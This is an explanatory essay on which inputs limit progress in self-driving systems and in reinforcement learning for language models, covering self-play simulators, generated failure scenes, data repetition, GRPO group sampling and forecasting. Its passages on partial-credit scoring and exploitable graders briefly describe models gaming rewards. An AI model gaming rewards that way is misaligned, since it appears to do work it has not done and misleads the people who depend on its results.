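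Between versions 13 and 14, FSD improved from 489 to about 1,950 miles per critical intervention. A difference that large can be detected in about 10,000 miles of driving, over which the older version would need about 20 interventions, so testing for it can't have been much of an obstacle. Validation matters more for the smaller changes between builds and for proving that a robotaxi is safe without a supervisor.

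Tesla could find out whether validation or training is the limit by temporarily increasing its test mileage without changing how it trains its models. If good builds then reached customers sooner, validation had been delaying them. If the extra testing mostly confirmed that new builds were barely better than old ones, the limit would be in training, and Tesla would still need to find out whether it was short of examples, compute or capacity in the car's chip.

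## Checking whether compute can make the missing examples

If a company could produce useful failures on a computer, its shortage of examples would be a shortage of compute, and buying more chips would fix it. Developers have tried letting models practise against copies of themselves, generating new versions of rare events, and using more compute to train on the examples they already have. Each method can replace some real examples. A forecast has to estimate how many, and at what point extra compute stops replacing any more.

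### Driving against copies of itself

In self-play, the same model controls every car in a simulator. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more skilful as the model improves, so it keeps producing harder situations that nobody had to design.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving model this way in a simulator called GIGAFLOW (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The model had only six million parameters and trained without any human driving data. Each simulated world placed up to 150 road users at random on one of eight artificial maps and gave them destinations. The software rewarded them for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes, and penalised them for collisions, running red lights and harsh braking. It weighted these rewards and penalties differently for each road user, so some drove cautiously, some ran red lights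 and a few drove against the traffic. No road user could see another's weights or destination, so the model had to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about a billion miles, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). It cost less than $8,000, based on the researchers' price of under $5 per million kilometres. Tesla's customers take about three weeks to drive the same distance with FSD.

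As the model improved, informative events became rare even in the simulator, and most of its experience was ordinary driving from which it had almost nothing left to learn. The training software therefore discarded up to 80 percent of the samples and kept those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. A company searching its fleet recordings does much the same, but a wasted kilometre in GIGAFLOW costs almost nothing to simulate.

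Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the model on three public benchmarks. CARLA has hand-designed hazards along routes of one to three kilometres, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded real driving. The model beat the best specialised system on each benchmark without training on any of their data. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that five were avoidable and the model's fault. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they blamed none on the model. Many of the other collisions happened because a simulated vehicle swerved into the car or a scene began with two road users overlapping. The researchers made these judgements themselves, but they published videos of every case. The model's scores on all three benchmarks levelled off during training, perhaps because few of the remaining failures were its fault.

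In a longer simulated test, the model averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The comparison is heavily biased in the model's favour because all the other road users in the test were copies of it, with settings that put safety first.

### What the self-play world leaves out

GIGAFLOW doesn't simulate cameras. The model received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, with some noise, so it never had to recognise a cyclist in low sun. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they largely left out perception and tested only in simulation. Adding realistic camera images would require much more compute per kilometre. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that compromises between speed and realism. It produces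 images from the driver's viewpoint and is still fast enough for self-play. The paper bases its training procedure on DAgger instead of reinforcement learning because DAgger needs fewer samples.

The GIGAFLOW simulator also lacks odd events. It represents every fixed obstacle as a vehicle that doesn't move, so a mattress on the motorway is the same as a parked car. Another billion kilometres of simulated driving would give the model more practice with events the simulator's rules allow, but it wouldn't add events they leave out, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

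Copies of a model that train together can also develop habits that humans don't share. On the narrow street, they might learn that the faster car always goes first, which would be dangerous when a human expects the car nearest the gap to pull in. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a second model that rewards the driver for behaving like a human. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also adds human driving to self-play, but only a little. If a small amount is enough, compute can replace most recordings of ordinary driving, which Tesla already has plenty of.

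*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Apple's GIGAFLOW results with another simulator, PufferDrive, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting models didn't perform as well. This suggests that success depends on details of the method as well as the amount of compute, but it doesn't refute Apple's results, because the team had made major changes to the training process.

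### Generating variations of real failures

Another approach starts from recorded failures and generates new versions of them. *World Engine* (2026) tests this on public data and on a driver-assistance system from the Chinese technology company Huawei. The method has four steps:

1. A model trained on human driving plans a path through each recorded scene, and software flags the scenes where it would crash or leave the road.
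2. The software rebuilds each flagged scene in three dimensions, so that it can produce camera images from new positions.
3. A world model generates new behaviour for the surrounding traffic, such as a car cutting in more sharply.
4. The driving model practises in these scenes and learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

On the public data, the first step flagged 5,340 of about 52,000 training scenes. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training and tested the resulting models on 288 other scenes, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. A model passed a scene if it drove for four seconds without crashing or leaving the road.

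| Extra training | Scenes passed | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Recorded rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Generated scenes, replayed without interaction | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive scenes without the new traffic behaviour | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| The full method | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Extra training on the recorded rare scenes didn't help the model pass more scenes. Replaying generated scenes did help, but the car made much less progress, so it may have avoided some crashes by driving too cautiously. The full method cut failures by 58 percent without that loss of progress.

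The improved model also did better than one trained on twice as many real scenes. The researchers estimate that matching it with real data alone would take 10 to 14 times as much. They had only about 103,000 scenes, twice what the original model used, so the estimate comes from extending a curve far beyond its last measured point.

Huawei's base model had trained on about 80,000 hours of driving and started out much stronger. World Engine training reduced its simulated collisions by 45.5 percent when other cars cut in, 24.1 percent at intersections and 15.8 percent with pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers also drove both versions for about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The original needed one safety intervention and the improved version needed none. If two equally good models had one intervention between them, it would fall to the original half the time. By the rule of three, 200 kilometres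 without an intervention shows only that the improved version needs one less than once every 67 kilometres. The road test is therefore far too short to confirm the substantial gains in simulation.

### What the companies have shown

There is much less public evidence that the best-known driving world models produce useful training examples. In February, Waymo (2026) presented one built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It generates matching camera images and lidar scans (distance measurements made with lasers) from a text prompt. Waymo showed generated scenes of its car encountering a tornado, an elephant and a lorry facing the wrong way. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) described the scenes as training for unusual situations. Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no figures for how much the scenes improved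 its driving.

Tesla's simulator generates video for all eight of the car's cameras at once. Elluswamy presented it at a computer-vision conference in the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). According to a summary posted by Sawyer Merritt, Tesla uses the simulator for testing, training and reinforcement learning. Engineers can insert a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, or replay an old failure with a new model. The summary lists evaluation as the hardest challenge, because models that do well offline may still fail on the road. That fits Musk's statement that validation was the limit, and it makes the simulator at least as important for testing as for producing examples.

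The British company Wayve presents its latest world model, GAIA-3, mainly as a testing tool. The model has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor, described in *GAIA-2* (2025), according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. Autonomous Vehicle International reported Wayve's claims that tests in GAIA-3 closely match real-world results and that far fewer synthetic tests have to be rejected. Even if both claims are true, they concern the quality of the tests, and good tests aren't necessarily good training examples.

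*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) also presents its world model as a way to evaluate driving software. NVIDIA has demonstrated that its Alpamayo 1 model can drive inside a scene that the world model generates in real time. Measuring whether training on generated scenes improves driving would require two driving models that differ only in that training, and enough miles on real roads to detect a difference between them.

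### Failures that nobody has recorded

A world model can combine elements of its recordings in new ways, such as by putting a cyclist, heavy rain and a badly parked van on the same narrow street. Many rare failures are probably unusual combinations like this, and developers can use compute to generate plenty of them.

Events unlike anything in the recordings are much harder to produce. The model gives them little or no probability, so generating more scenes at random would rarely produce one. Engineers can ask for a particular event, as Waymo did with the elephant, but only if somebody thinks of it first. *World Engine* lists this among its limitations, since its first step can find only the types of failure already in the driving logs.

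Waymo addresses this by starting with a model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so that it can generate situations Waymo's cars have never met. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded, which adds real events from well beyond its fleet. This footage is still skewed towards events that people film, and a video of an elephant on a road doesn't show how the drivers behind a robotaxi would react if it stopped for one.

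A generated event can also be wrong even if it looks right. World Engine's images become less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded path, and its simulated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than its cars. A driving model trained with simulated cyclists who always give way may learn to pass them too closely, and more training in that simulator would only reinforce the mistake.

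Generated scenes therefore depend on a continuing supply of real failures. In the growth equation, generated scenes raise c, the fraction by which each usable intervention improves the car. If practising on hundreds of variations raised c tenfold, every tenfold gain in miles per intervention would take a tenth of the time. Each gain would still take ten times as long as the one before, because a better car has fewer new failures to vary. Huawei's stronger model likewise had a much smaller share of its recorded scenes flagged as failures.

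### Training again on the same examples

The simplest way to use more compute is to go over the same data again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 language models to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value. Their formula converts it into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the equivalent number of fresh tokens. R* measures how slowly repeated tokens lose value, and the researchers estimated it at about 15. With 100 billion unique tokens and four passes, R is 3 and D′ is 372 billion, so the model learns almost as much as it would from 400 billion fresh tokens.

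| Passes over 100 billion tokens | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of one more pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 97% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 79% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 36% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion | 7% |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.60 trillion | 0.1% |

Every pass uses the same amount of compute, so the last column shows how the same compute replaces less and less new data. The total can't exceed the equivalent of U × (1 + R*) new tokens, or 1.6 trillion in this example, however many passes the model makes.

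Muennighoff and colleagues tested the favourable end of the table with a model of 8.7 billion parameters. After four passes over 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than after one pass over 178 billion. They also found that code could make up to half of the training data without hurting performance on language tasks. A developer short of one kind of example may therefore be able to use a related kind.

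The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition because it never predicts that more training will make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw models get worse with more training in some of their runs, including models that made 44 passes over the data. Kim and colleagues saw this too, and point out that Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out when fitting the formula.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text directly. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text. They then looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, and found that it follows

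R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D counts all the tokens processed, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter this gives about 5.5 passes, and at 300 it gives about 10.6. In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, the average value doesn't fall to half until about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong used much smaller models for these measurements, with up to 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large ones.

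They also found that extra compute can make a model worse. In about a quarter of the runs they could check, repetition left the model worse than a single pass over the same text. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curve gives the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, extra compute raises the loss whether it goes into a larger model or more passes. With a billion unique tokens, the best model has 297 million parameters and makes 5.6 passes. By the 6ND rule, doubling the text increases the amount of useful compute nearly fourfold, so a larger cluster is more useful to a company that also has more data.

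### Better methods for scarce data

Chai and Xiong kept the training method fixed, but a better method can postpone the point where repetition stops helping. Kim and colleagues used about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorising. Trained on 200 million tokens, their best single model matched what the standard method would achieve with 2.09 times as much text. Averaging the predictions of five such models raised the multiple to 3.75. The earlier fivefold figure is an extrapolation to unlimited compute.

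Training five models, each with about twice as many passes over the data, takes roughly ten times the compute of training the best single model. This raised the equivalent amount of text from 418 million tokens to 750 million, a factor of about 1.8.

Averaging several models would also be impractical in a car, because the chip would have to run all of them. Kim and colleagues partly solved this problem by averaging eight models, then training a single model, an eighth of the group's size, on text the group had generated. The single model kept 83 percent of the improvement. A carmaker could similarly use the extra compute in the data centre without needing a larger chip in the car, though nobody has shown that the method saves as much data in driving.

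The largest saving in data came from further training on mathematical text. Eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 percent across three tests, while one model trained conventionally on 73 billion scored 39.2 percent. Part of that gain came from correcting poor settings, since smaller batches of examples alone raised the 4-billion-token score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. The 73-billion-token model used the original settings, so it might have improved with better ones too.

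The type of model also affects how much it can learn from repeated data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from text, do better than ordinary language models when data is scarce.

A driving company would usually want to repeat only its rare failures, which is riskier than repeating everything. Muennighoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times significantly damaged a model. Chai and Xiong found that concentrating the repeats on fewer samples raised the loss. Training a driving model repeatedly on the same hundred interventions could therefore do more harm than good. Varying the scenes avoids exact repetition, which may be one reason World Engine's generated scenes helped when the recorded ones didn't.

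### Measuring how many examples compute replaces

A developer can measure the exchange rate for any of these methods:

1. Set aside a test set of real failures that happened after the simulator's training data ends.
2. Train the driving model on a quarter, half and all of the remaining real examples, and plot its failure rate on the test set against the number of examples.
3. Go back to the model trained on a quarter of the examples and spend extra compute on it in stages, using repeated or generated examples.
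4. After each stage, read from the plot how many real examples would have given the same failure rate.
5. Divide the increase since the previous stage by the compute added in that stage, including the compute for generating scenes.

If engineers start with a quarter of the data, they can check whether compute can replace some or all of the other three quarters without extrapolating the curve past its last measured point.

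Suppose a company has 4,000 usable failures, starts with 1,000 of them and gets the following results. The numbers are invented, and an hour on one GPU costs $3.

| Extra GPU-hours in total | Equivalent real failures | Failures replaced per added GPU-hour | Compute cost per failure replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 10 | $0.30 |
| 200 | 2,800 | 8 | $0.38 |
| 400 | 3,200 | 2 | $1.50 |
| 800 | 3,300 | 0.25 | $12 |

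If finding and labelling a real failure costs $5, generating examples is cheaper up to 400 GPU-hours, and collecting them is cheaper after that. Generation still averages only about $1 per failure over all 800 hours, which obscures how few new failures the later hours produce. Engineers should therefore judge each stage by the new failures it adds.

World Engine's published figures allow a rough estimate of how many real scenes each GPU-hour of extra training replaced. The extra training took 11 hours, or 88 GPU-hours if it ran on eight H100s as the original training did. It improved the model more than adding about 52,000 real scenes, so each GPU-hour replaced at least 590 scenes. If the extra training was worth 14 times the data, as an extrapolation suggests, the rate would be about 8,000 scenes per GPU-hour. Neither rate includes the compute for rebuilding and simulating the scenes. The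 rate then fell quickly because further rounds of training tended to make the model unstable. The researchers suspect that its 58 million parameters were too few to absorb more corrections, but they don't know whether a larger model would avoid the problem.

The test set should also separate failures that resemble something in the simulator's training data from those that don't. If generated scenes reduce only the first kind, compute is replacing additional real examples of known faults, and the company still needs its fleet to discover new ones. Tesla could estimate how much that matters by counting how many of the usable interventions it logs each month show a fault its simulator had never produced.

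## Applying the same checks to reinforcement learning for language models

Developers train language models partly on checkable tasks, such as maths problems with known answers and software bugs with automatic tests. Each attempt produces an outcome, and we can calculate with simple arithmetic how many outcomes the model can learn from.

### Learning from differences in scores

The model attempts each task several times, and the attempts differ because it chooses each token partly at random. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training software then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.

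A widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt with the others in its group. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an open training system, gives the formula:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

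Let p be the probability that one attempt passes, and G the number of attempts in a group. All of them pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group is mixed is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table uses groups of 16 and a stock of 50,000 equally difficult tasks.

| Chance that an attempt passes | Chance that a group is mixed | Mixed groups from 50,000 tasks | Attempts per mixed group |
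|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.99% | nearly 50,000 | 16 |
| 90% | 81% | 40,700 | 20 |
| 99% | 15% | 7,400 | 108 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 800 | 1,007 |

Once failures are rare, the number of attempts per mixed group is close to the number of attempts per failure, so it grows as the model improves, as miles per intervention does in driving. In *DAPO*'s training records, the share of tasks on which every attempt passed kept rising, which is the start of this process.

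The formula also gives a task that the model passes 1 percent of the time the same chance of producing a mixed group as one that it passes 99 percent of the time. As the model improves, some hard tasks become useful, so a varied stock of tasks lasts longer than the table implies. How much longer depends on how many tasks are just beyond the model's current ability.

### Keeping the groups mixed

*DAPO*'s remedy is dynamic sampling, in which the software keeps drawing tasks until it has a full batch of mixed groups. This was the last of several changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, and it raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 percent. Part of that gain may depend on the earlier changes.

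Dynamic sampling uses compute to make up for a shortage of informative tasks. If the typical task has a pass rate of 99 percent, the software has to generate nearly seven times as many attempts to fill a batch. *DAPO* argues that this needn't slow training much, because a few very long answers take up most of the generation time. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the method substantially increased the compute needed without reliably improving performance.

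Dynamic sampling also discards hard tasks when none of the attempts pass. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes varying the number of attempts so that the model can learn from these tasks. At a pass rate of 1 percent, 16 attempts have a 15 percent chance of including both passes and failures, and 128 attempts have a 72 percent chance. Using eight times the compute to make a usable group about five times as likely may be worthwhile if new tasks are expensive.

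Developers can also replace easy tasks with harder ones or use finer scores. A software task might have ten tests that fail before the repair, and an attempt that makes six of them pass could score higher than one that makes none pass. The group would then still produce a training signal even if no attempt passed all ten. However, the model may learn to collect partial credit without completing the work.

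*DAPO* scores only the final answer, to avoid graders that a model can learn to exploit. To make answers easy to check, its developers had a language model rewrite problems so that each answer was a whole number. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the rewritten problem asked for a + b + c. The rewriting kept each problem's mathematics and removed a source of grading errors.

### Toby Ord's argument that this training scales poorly

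A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. The exact amount is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives one bit at a pass rate of 50 percent, 0.08 bits at 99 percent and 0.011 bits at 99.9 percent. An attempt can run to 16,000 tokens, and at that length the model receives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per generated token. In pre-training, every token of text provides a result, which carries about 2.8 bits at Chinchilla's loss of 1.97.

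Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who studies AI scaling, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. The shortage of information fits his conclusion, but his main evidence came from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. His argument goes as follows:

1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised o1's score on a maths benchmark from about 20 to 80 percent.
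2. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much. The o3 chart roughly agrees, with a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.
3. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times more compute for answering is worth about as much as 100 times more for pre-training, which was roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.
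4. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does, a step of that size would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

The first increases in reinforcement learning added relatively little to total training compute because it started as a tiny part of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put it at 3.75 percent of pre-training compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Multiplying that amount by ten would increase total training compute by about a third, and multiplying it by ten again would make the new total about three and a half times as large. When Ord wrote, he thought the leading laboratories were close to the end of the stage in which large increases added relatively little to the total.

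Counting bits helps to explain why reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach facts, but it doesn't establish how useful a bit from ordinary text is compared with a bit from a graded attempt. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, about 92 percent of the loss on ordinary text is unpredictability that no model could remove. A graded attempt provides far less information, but all of it concerns whether the model can do the task.

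A forecaster objected to how much answering compute Ord treated as equivalent to a given amount of training compute. METR, a research organisation, measures how long the tasks that a model can complete would take a person. GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of about ten minutes however much it wrote, while GPT-5 reached tasks of more than two hours. For harder tasks, no practical amount of extra answering compute can replace better training. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible for the improvement, because GPT-5 may also have had better pre-training and data.

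Ord's evidence also doesn't establish which input was scarce. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and the curves don't show whether the company added tasks as it added compute. If the tasks stayed the same, the shallow slope measures the value of more practice on those tasks. A shortage of tasks would produce the same shallow slope and make compute look ineffective.

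### More compute on the same tasks

Khatri and colleagues tested that situation directly. Their study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 maths problems, of which they held back 1,000 for testing. More compute meant more passes over the same problems. They described the results with a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

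R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the paper's best training method. At that value, the model achieves 80 percent of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94 percent at four times and 98.5 percent at eight times. Going from four to eight times C_mid uses as much compute as all the training before it and adds just over 4 percent of the possible gain.

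The middle of this curve looks almost straight when the compute axis is logarithmic, so Ord's straight lines and Khatri and colleagues' ceiling are compatible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes as approximations to the same learning process. It also reports that the reliability of the fitted curves depended on the mix of training tasks and on the subject of the test. Khatri and colleagues' largest run followed its predicted curve from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, but a tenfold extrapolation would need much stronger support than this single doubling.

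A plateau doesn't show which limit caused it. In an early version of the training method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecaster who saw only the first curve might have blamed the plateau on a shortage of tasks, although rounding errors were partly responsible.

Leaving out groups with identical scores also raised the ceiling, as did permanently removing any problem that the model had passed at least 90 percent of the time. But when Khatri and colleagues removed single components from the finished method, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Identical runs also varied by about 0.02 in their fitted ceilings. Better task selection therefore clearly saves compute, but the evidence that it raises the final score is weaker.

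Changing the number of attempts per problem between 8 and 32 made almost no difference when the total number of attempts stayed the same. The mixed-group formula gives a similar result for easy tasks. At a pass rate of 99 percent, 768 attempts produce about 7.4 mixed groups in groups of 8 and 6.6 in groups of 32.

Model size had a clearer effect. Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters at a time, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The small model's size was therefore limiting its performance. Allowing longer answers also raised the performance ceiling, although it slowed early progress.

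Khatri and colleagues didn't vary the number of problems, so their study can't show whether adding new tasks would have helped more than adding compute. Cheng and colleagues provide a little evidence on this question. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 maths problems, then trained another copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding tasks. The added tasks improved coding, but the gains didn't carry over to every other subject. A fairly small number of tasks of a new kind can therefore teach a model something that maths practice doesn't.

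Cheng and colleagues also found that training made the model's attempts more alike. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training on maths. In mathematics, trained models often solved more problems than the original with one attempt but fewer with 1,024. If a model never solves a problem, training has no successes to reinforce. But training didn't always reduce the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the original model rarely solved, training raised that share from 34 to 51 percent.

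### Thousands of software repairs, or one maths problem

Software repair offers better evidence of a data shortage. In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 146,568 candidate tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, each based on a code change that fixed a reported fault. They discarded 123,179 because the software wouldn't install under their standard settings. They then ran the tests before and after the original repair, and kept a task only if at least one failing test passed afterwards. That left 10,169 tasks, about one in 14.

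Several commercial language models attempted the tasks, and Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 8,209 of the successful attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, rose from 6.4 to 38.0 percent. Performance improved with the number of examples and had not levelled off at the full 8,209.

The final training run took 12 hours on eight GPUs, which costs about $290 at $3 per GPU-hour, or less than four cents per example. Building the tasks and generating the solutions must have cost far more. A laboratory that could pay for that work could easily afford more training compute, so the supply of examples was the more important limit.

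That result doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues used imitation learning and postponed reinforcement learning because of the engineering it required. Their model learned from complete solutions by stronger models, so it got far more information per task than a pass or fail grade provides. A frontier model has fewer stronger models to learn from.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly contrary result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model, on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail and, in a separate run, on a different problem. The better run raised the model's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0 to 73.6 percent.

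| Training problems | Average score on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| 1 | 35.7% |
| 2 | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 35.9% |
| 7,500 | 36.7% |

One problem can supply more than a million outcomes. The software made 1,024 attempts at it in every training step, and the model began to overfit only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts. The model's pass rate on the training problem approached 100 percent within the first 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. The mixed-group formula helps explain why, since even at a pass rate of 99 percent, about 10 of the 128 groups of eight attempts in each step would still be mixed. Wang and colleagues also rewarded variety in the model's answers, and found that progress largely stopped after about step 150 without that reward.

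Most of the improvement probably came from abilities the model already had. It could nearly solve the sail problem before training, and it gained partly by learning to present answers in the expected format. Rewarding only variety, without checking any answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, gained only 1.5 points on average from training on one problem and 2.3 from training on all 1,209.

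Some of the Qwen gains may also come from memorised benchmark answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested a larger Qwen2.5 model on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards improved it steadily, but random or incorrect ones did not, even though faulty rewards had raised its score on the published benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training with incorrect rewards still improved Qwen3-8B, but not comparable Llama and OLMo models. Both papers treat their results as evidence that Qwen models had already seen test material.

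The results change when a model has less untapped ability. Wang and colleagues also trained a Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Training on one problem raised its average score by 6.9 points, four problems by 9.4 and sixteen by 10.5, and the full set raised it even more. This suggests that the number of tasks matters more once a model has made the easy gains. Forecasters should therefore be careful about applying the one-problem result to frontier models, which have already had extensive reinforcement learning.

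### What a training environment is worth

A training environment consists of a task, the software in which the model works on it, and a grader. Laboratories rarely publish what they pay for one. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says that they spend thousands to millions of dollars on data that closely resembles popular benchmarks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reportedly puts their spending on human-made data in the single-digit billions, but that figure covers more than environments.

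Interconnects regards data as the key to progress in AI research. If that is right, a rapid rise on one benchmark may partly reflect laboratories buying or building suitable tasks. It would be weaker evidence of how quickly the same models are improving at work for which nobody has built an environment.

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, argues that cheap tasks waste compute. A badly made task can be so easy that it produces no mixed groups, or its grader can reward wrong answers, but the laboratory still pays for every attempt. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument, but we can use Khatri and colleagues' figures to check roughly when it holds.

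Their largest run spent 100,000 GPU-hours on about 52,000 problems, or 1.9 GPU-hours per problem, which comes to about $6 at $3 an hour. A better-made problem that taught the model twice as much per GPU-hour would save about $6 of compute, so it would not be worth an extra $1,000. With 100 times the compute on the same number of problems, the saving would be nearly $600.

Mechanize's argument therefore becomes stronger as laboratories use more compute on each task. It is stronger still near a plateau, where a new task may produce a gain that no amount of training on the old ones can match. Cheap tasks may still be sensible for a small laboratory with little compute.

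### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A laboratory can restart a software task from exactly the same state, so it can make 16 attempts at fixing the same bug, or a million, and pay only for compute. A driving company can replay a near miss only in a simulator, where the other drivers are simulated too. The software environment contains the actual program and its actual tests, so there is much less to simulate incorrectly.

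Developers can also create software tasks by putting faults into working programs. Zeng and colleagues cite SWE-smith, a collection of 50,137 tasks made partly in this way from 128 code repositories. Their own 10,169 tasks came from 2,531 repositories. SWE-smith thus has about five times as many tasks from about a twentieth as many repositories, so a model may learn similar things from some of the extra tasks. A better language model can help create and filter the next set of tasks, but a better driving model can't do the same for real roads.

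Validation is easier too. At a failure rate of 1 percent, detecting a 20 percent improvement requires 355 failures, or 35,500 attempts, per model. Khatri and colleagues generated 16,000 test attempts every 100 training steps, so a test of that size is routine. But they used only 1,000 problems, and repeated attempts at the same problem aren't independent, so a reliable comparison would need more problems as well as more attempts.

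These advantages apply only where a program can judge the result. Tests can miss a bad repair, and much valuable work has no tests. Interconnects points out that AI research and software engineering as a whole lack simple forms of verification, and predicts that extending reinforcement learning to new fields will be slow, as progress in robotics has been. For instance, engineers may have to use a redesigned program for months before they know whether it is easier to maintain. A laboratory can't rerun those months 16 times, so training on such work could be outcome-constrained, much as it is for driving.

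## Putting the limit into a forecast

The scarce input can change over time, so a forecaster has to project every input, find which one limits the model's progress at each date, and then work out when the model will reach a given level.

### The procedure

1. Choose a measure of performance and the level that matters. Miles per critical intervention suits a forecast about supervised driving, but a forecast about robotaxis needs the crash rate with nobody at the wheel.
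2. Project each input separately, with low, central and high estimates. For driving, the inputs are fleet mileage, the usable share of interventions, training compute, test mileage and the capacity of the car's chip.
3. For each future date, work out what level each input would allow if the others were unlimited. The lowest of these levels is the forecast for that date, and the input that produces it is the limit.
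4. Find the date when the forecast reaches the chosen level, then repeat with the low and high estimates to get a range.
5. Make the same forecast from an earlier starting date, using only the data available then, and compare it with what happened.

Epoch AI followed the second and third steps in its older forecast for language models. It estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030, and found that power would probably be the first limit.

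| Input | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power, across a network of US data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
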